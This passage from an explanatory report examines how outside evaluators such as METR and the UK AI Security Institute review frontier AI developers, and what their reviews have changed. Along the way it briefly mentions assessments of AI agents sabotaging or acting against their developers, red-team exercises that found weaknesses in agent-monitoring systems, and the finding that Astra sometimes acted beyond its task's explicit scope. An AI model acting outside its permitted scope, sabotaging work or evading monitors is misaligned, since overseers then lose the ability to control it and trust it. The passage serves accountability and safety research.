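Unlike the Nebraska water manager, METR does not answer to both sides. A company can refuse to work with it again and donors can stop funding it, but the public and its representatives have no formal power over it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR's team can publish a warning but cannot order changes.

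METR can partly make up for this by working with several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. An evaluator with four partners loses less if it annoys one of them. A company that pulled out of a joint assessment would also have to explain why it left when the others stayed.

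Unlike METR, the UK AI Security Institute is publicly accountable, but only to the British government. The leading developers are mostly American and choose how much to show it. The institute can therefore act as a boundary organization between AI researchers and British ministers, but not so easily between American companies and the people their models affect. Accenture is furthest from being a boundary organization because its main tie is to a client. Audits under Illinois law could be accountable to both sides if a public official could reject a poor audit and the auditor still had the company's full records.

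Another possible route to outside review is through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and can request an external review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, pointed out that the trust had not done so when the August report came out. A reviewer appointed by the trust would still be close to the company, but would not owe the job to the managers who wrote the report.

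### What outside reviews have changed

Outside evaluators have had their clearest effects on the companies' documents. After METR objected to how Anthropic had described its staff survey, the company was expected to correct the passage, and METR wrote a second review to reflect the change. Much the same happened with an earlier report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revision it received on 3 March. These corrections made the reports more accurate but did not affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already in public use.

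Reviewers have also tested the companies' defences. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company can easily use such findings because each is a specific flaw it can repair without giving up a launch.

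Findings that bear on a release have had less visible effect. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and found that in a minority of cases it acted outside the scope of its task, even when the instructions made that scope explicit. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes the result as adding "texture rather than reassurance". OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its own finding that Astra respected limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve greatly and still misbehave sometimes. The institute's work may have led to stronger safeguards before the launch.

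Timing limits what many reviews could achieve. OpenAI announced its new training precautions on 18 August, before METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, so the published findings cannot have prompted the precautions. Readers outside OpenAI had only two days between the announcement that Astra was at the Critical level and the model's release, and the full system card appeared on the day of release. Comments made after a model is released can affect only its later safeguards or the next model.

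Anthropic's August risk report led to a more serious disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

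METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research the same day. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. METR had seen internal test scores, computing data and staff surveys, and had interviewed about 15 people.

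According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but allowed METR to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore check only part of the assessment and, unusually for an assessment, must rely on the evaluator's credibility in place of the missing data. The report is much more informative for readers who trust METR than for sceptics, who have little new evidence to examine.

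Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company, and without seeing the redacted text, outsiders cannot tell how much of it would help a competitor.

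McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Cotra had already said that, on her reading of METR's report, the company had crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. If Anthropic agreed and tightened its safeguards in response, this would be one of the clearest cases so far of an outside assessment affecting how a company applied its own rule, though Anthropic would still decide whether it had crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let at least some elected representatives see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.
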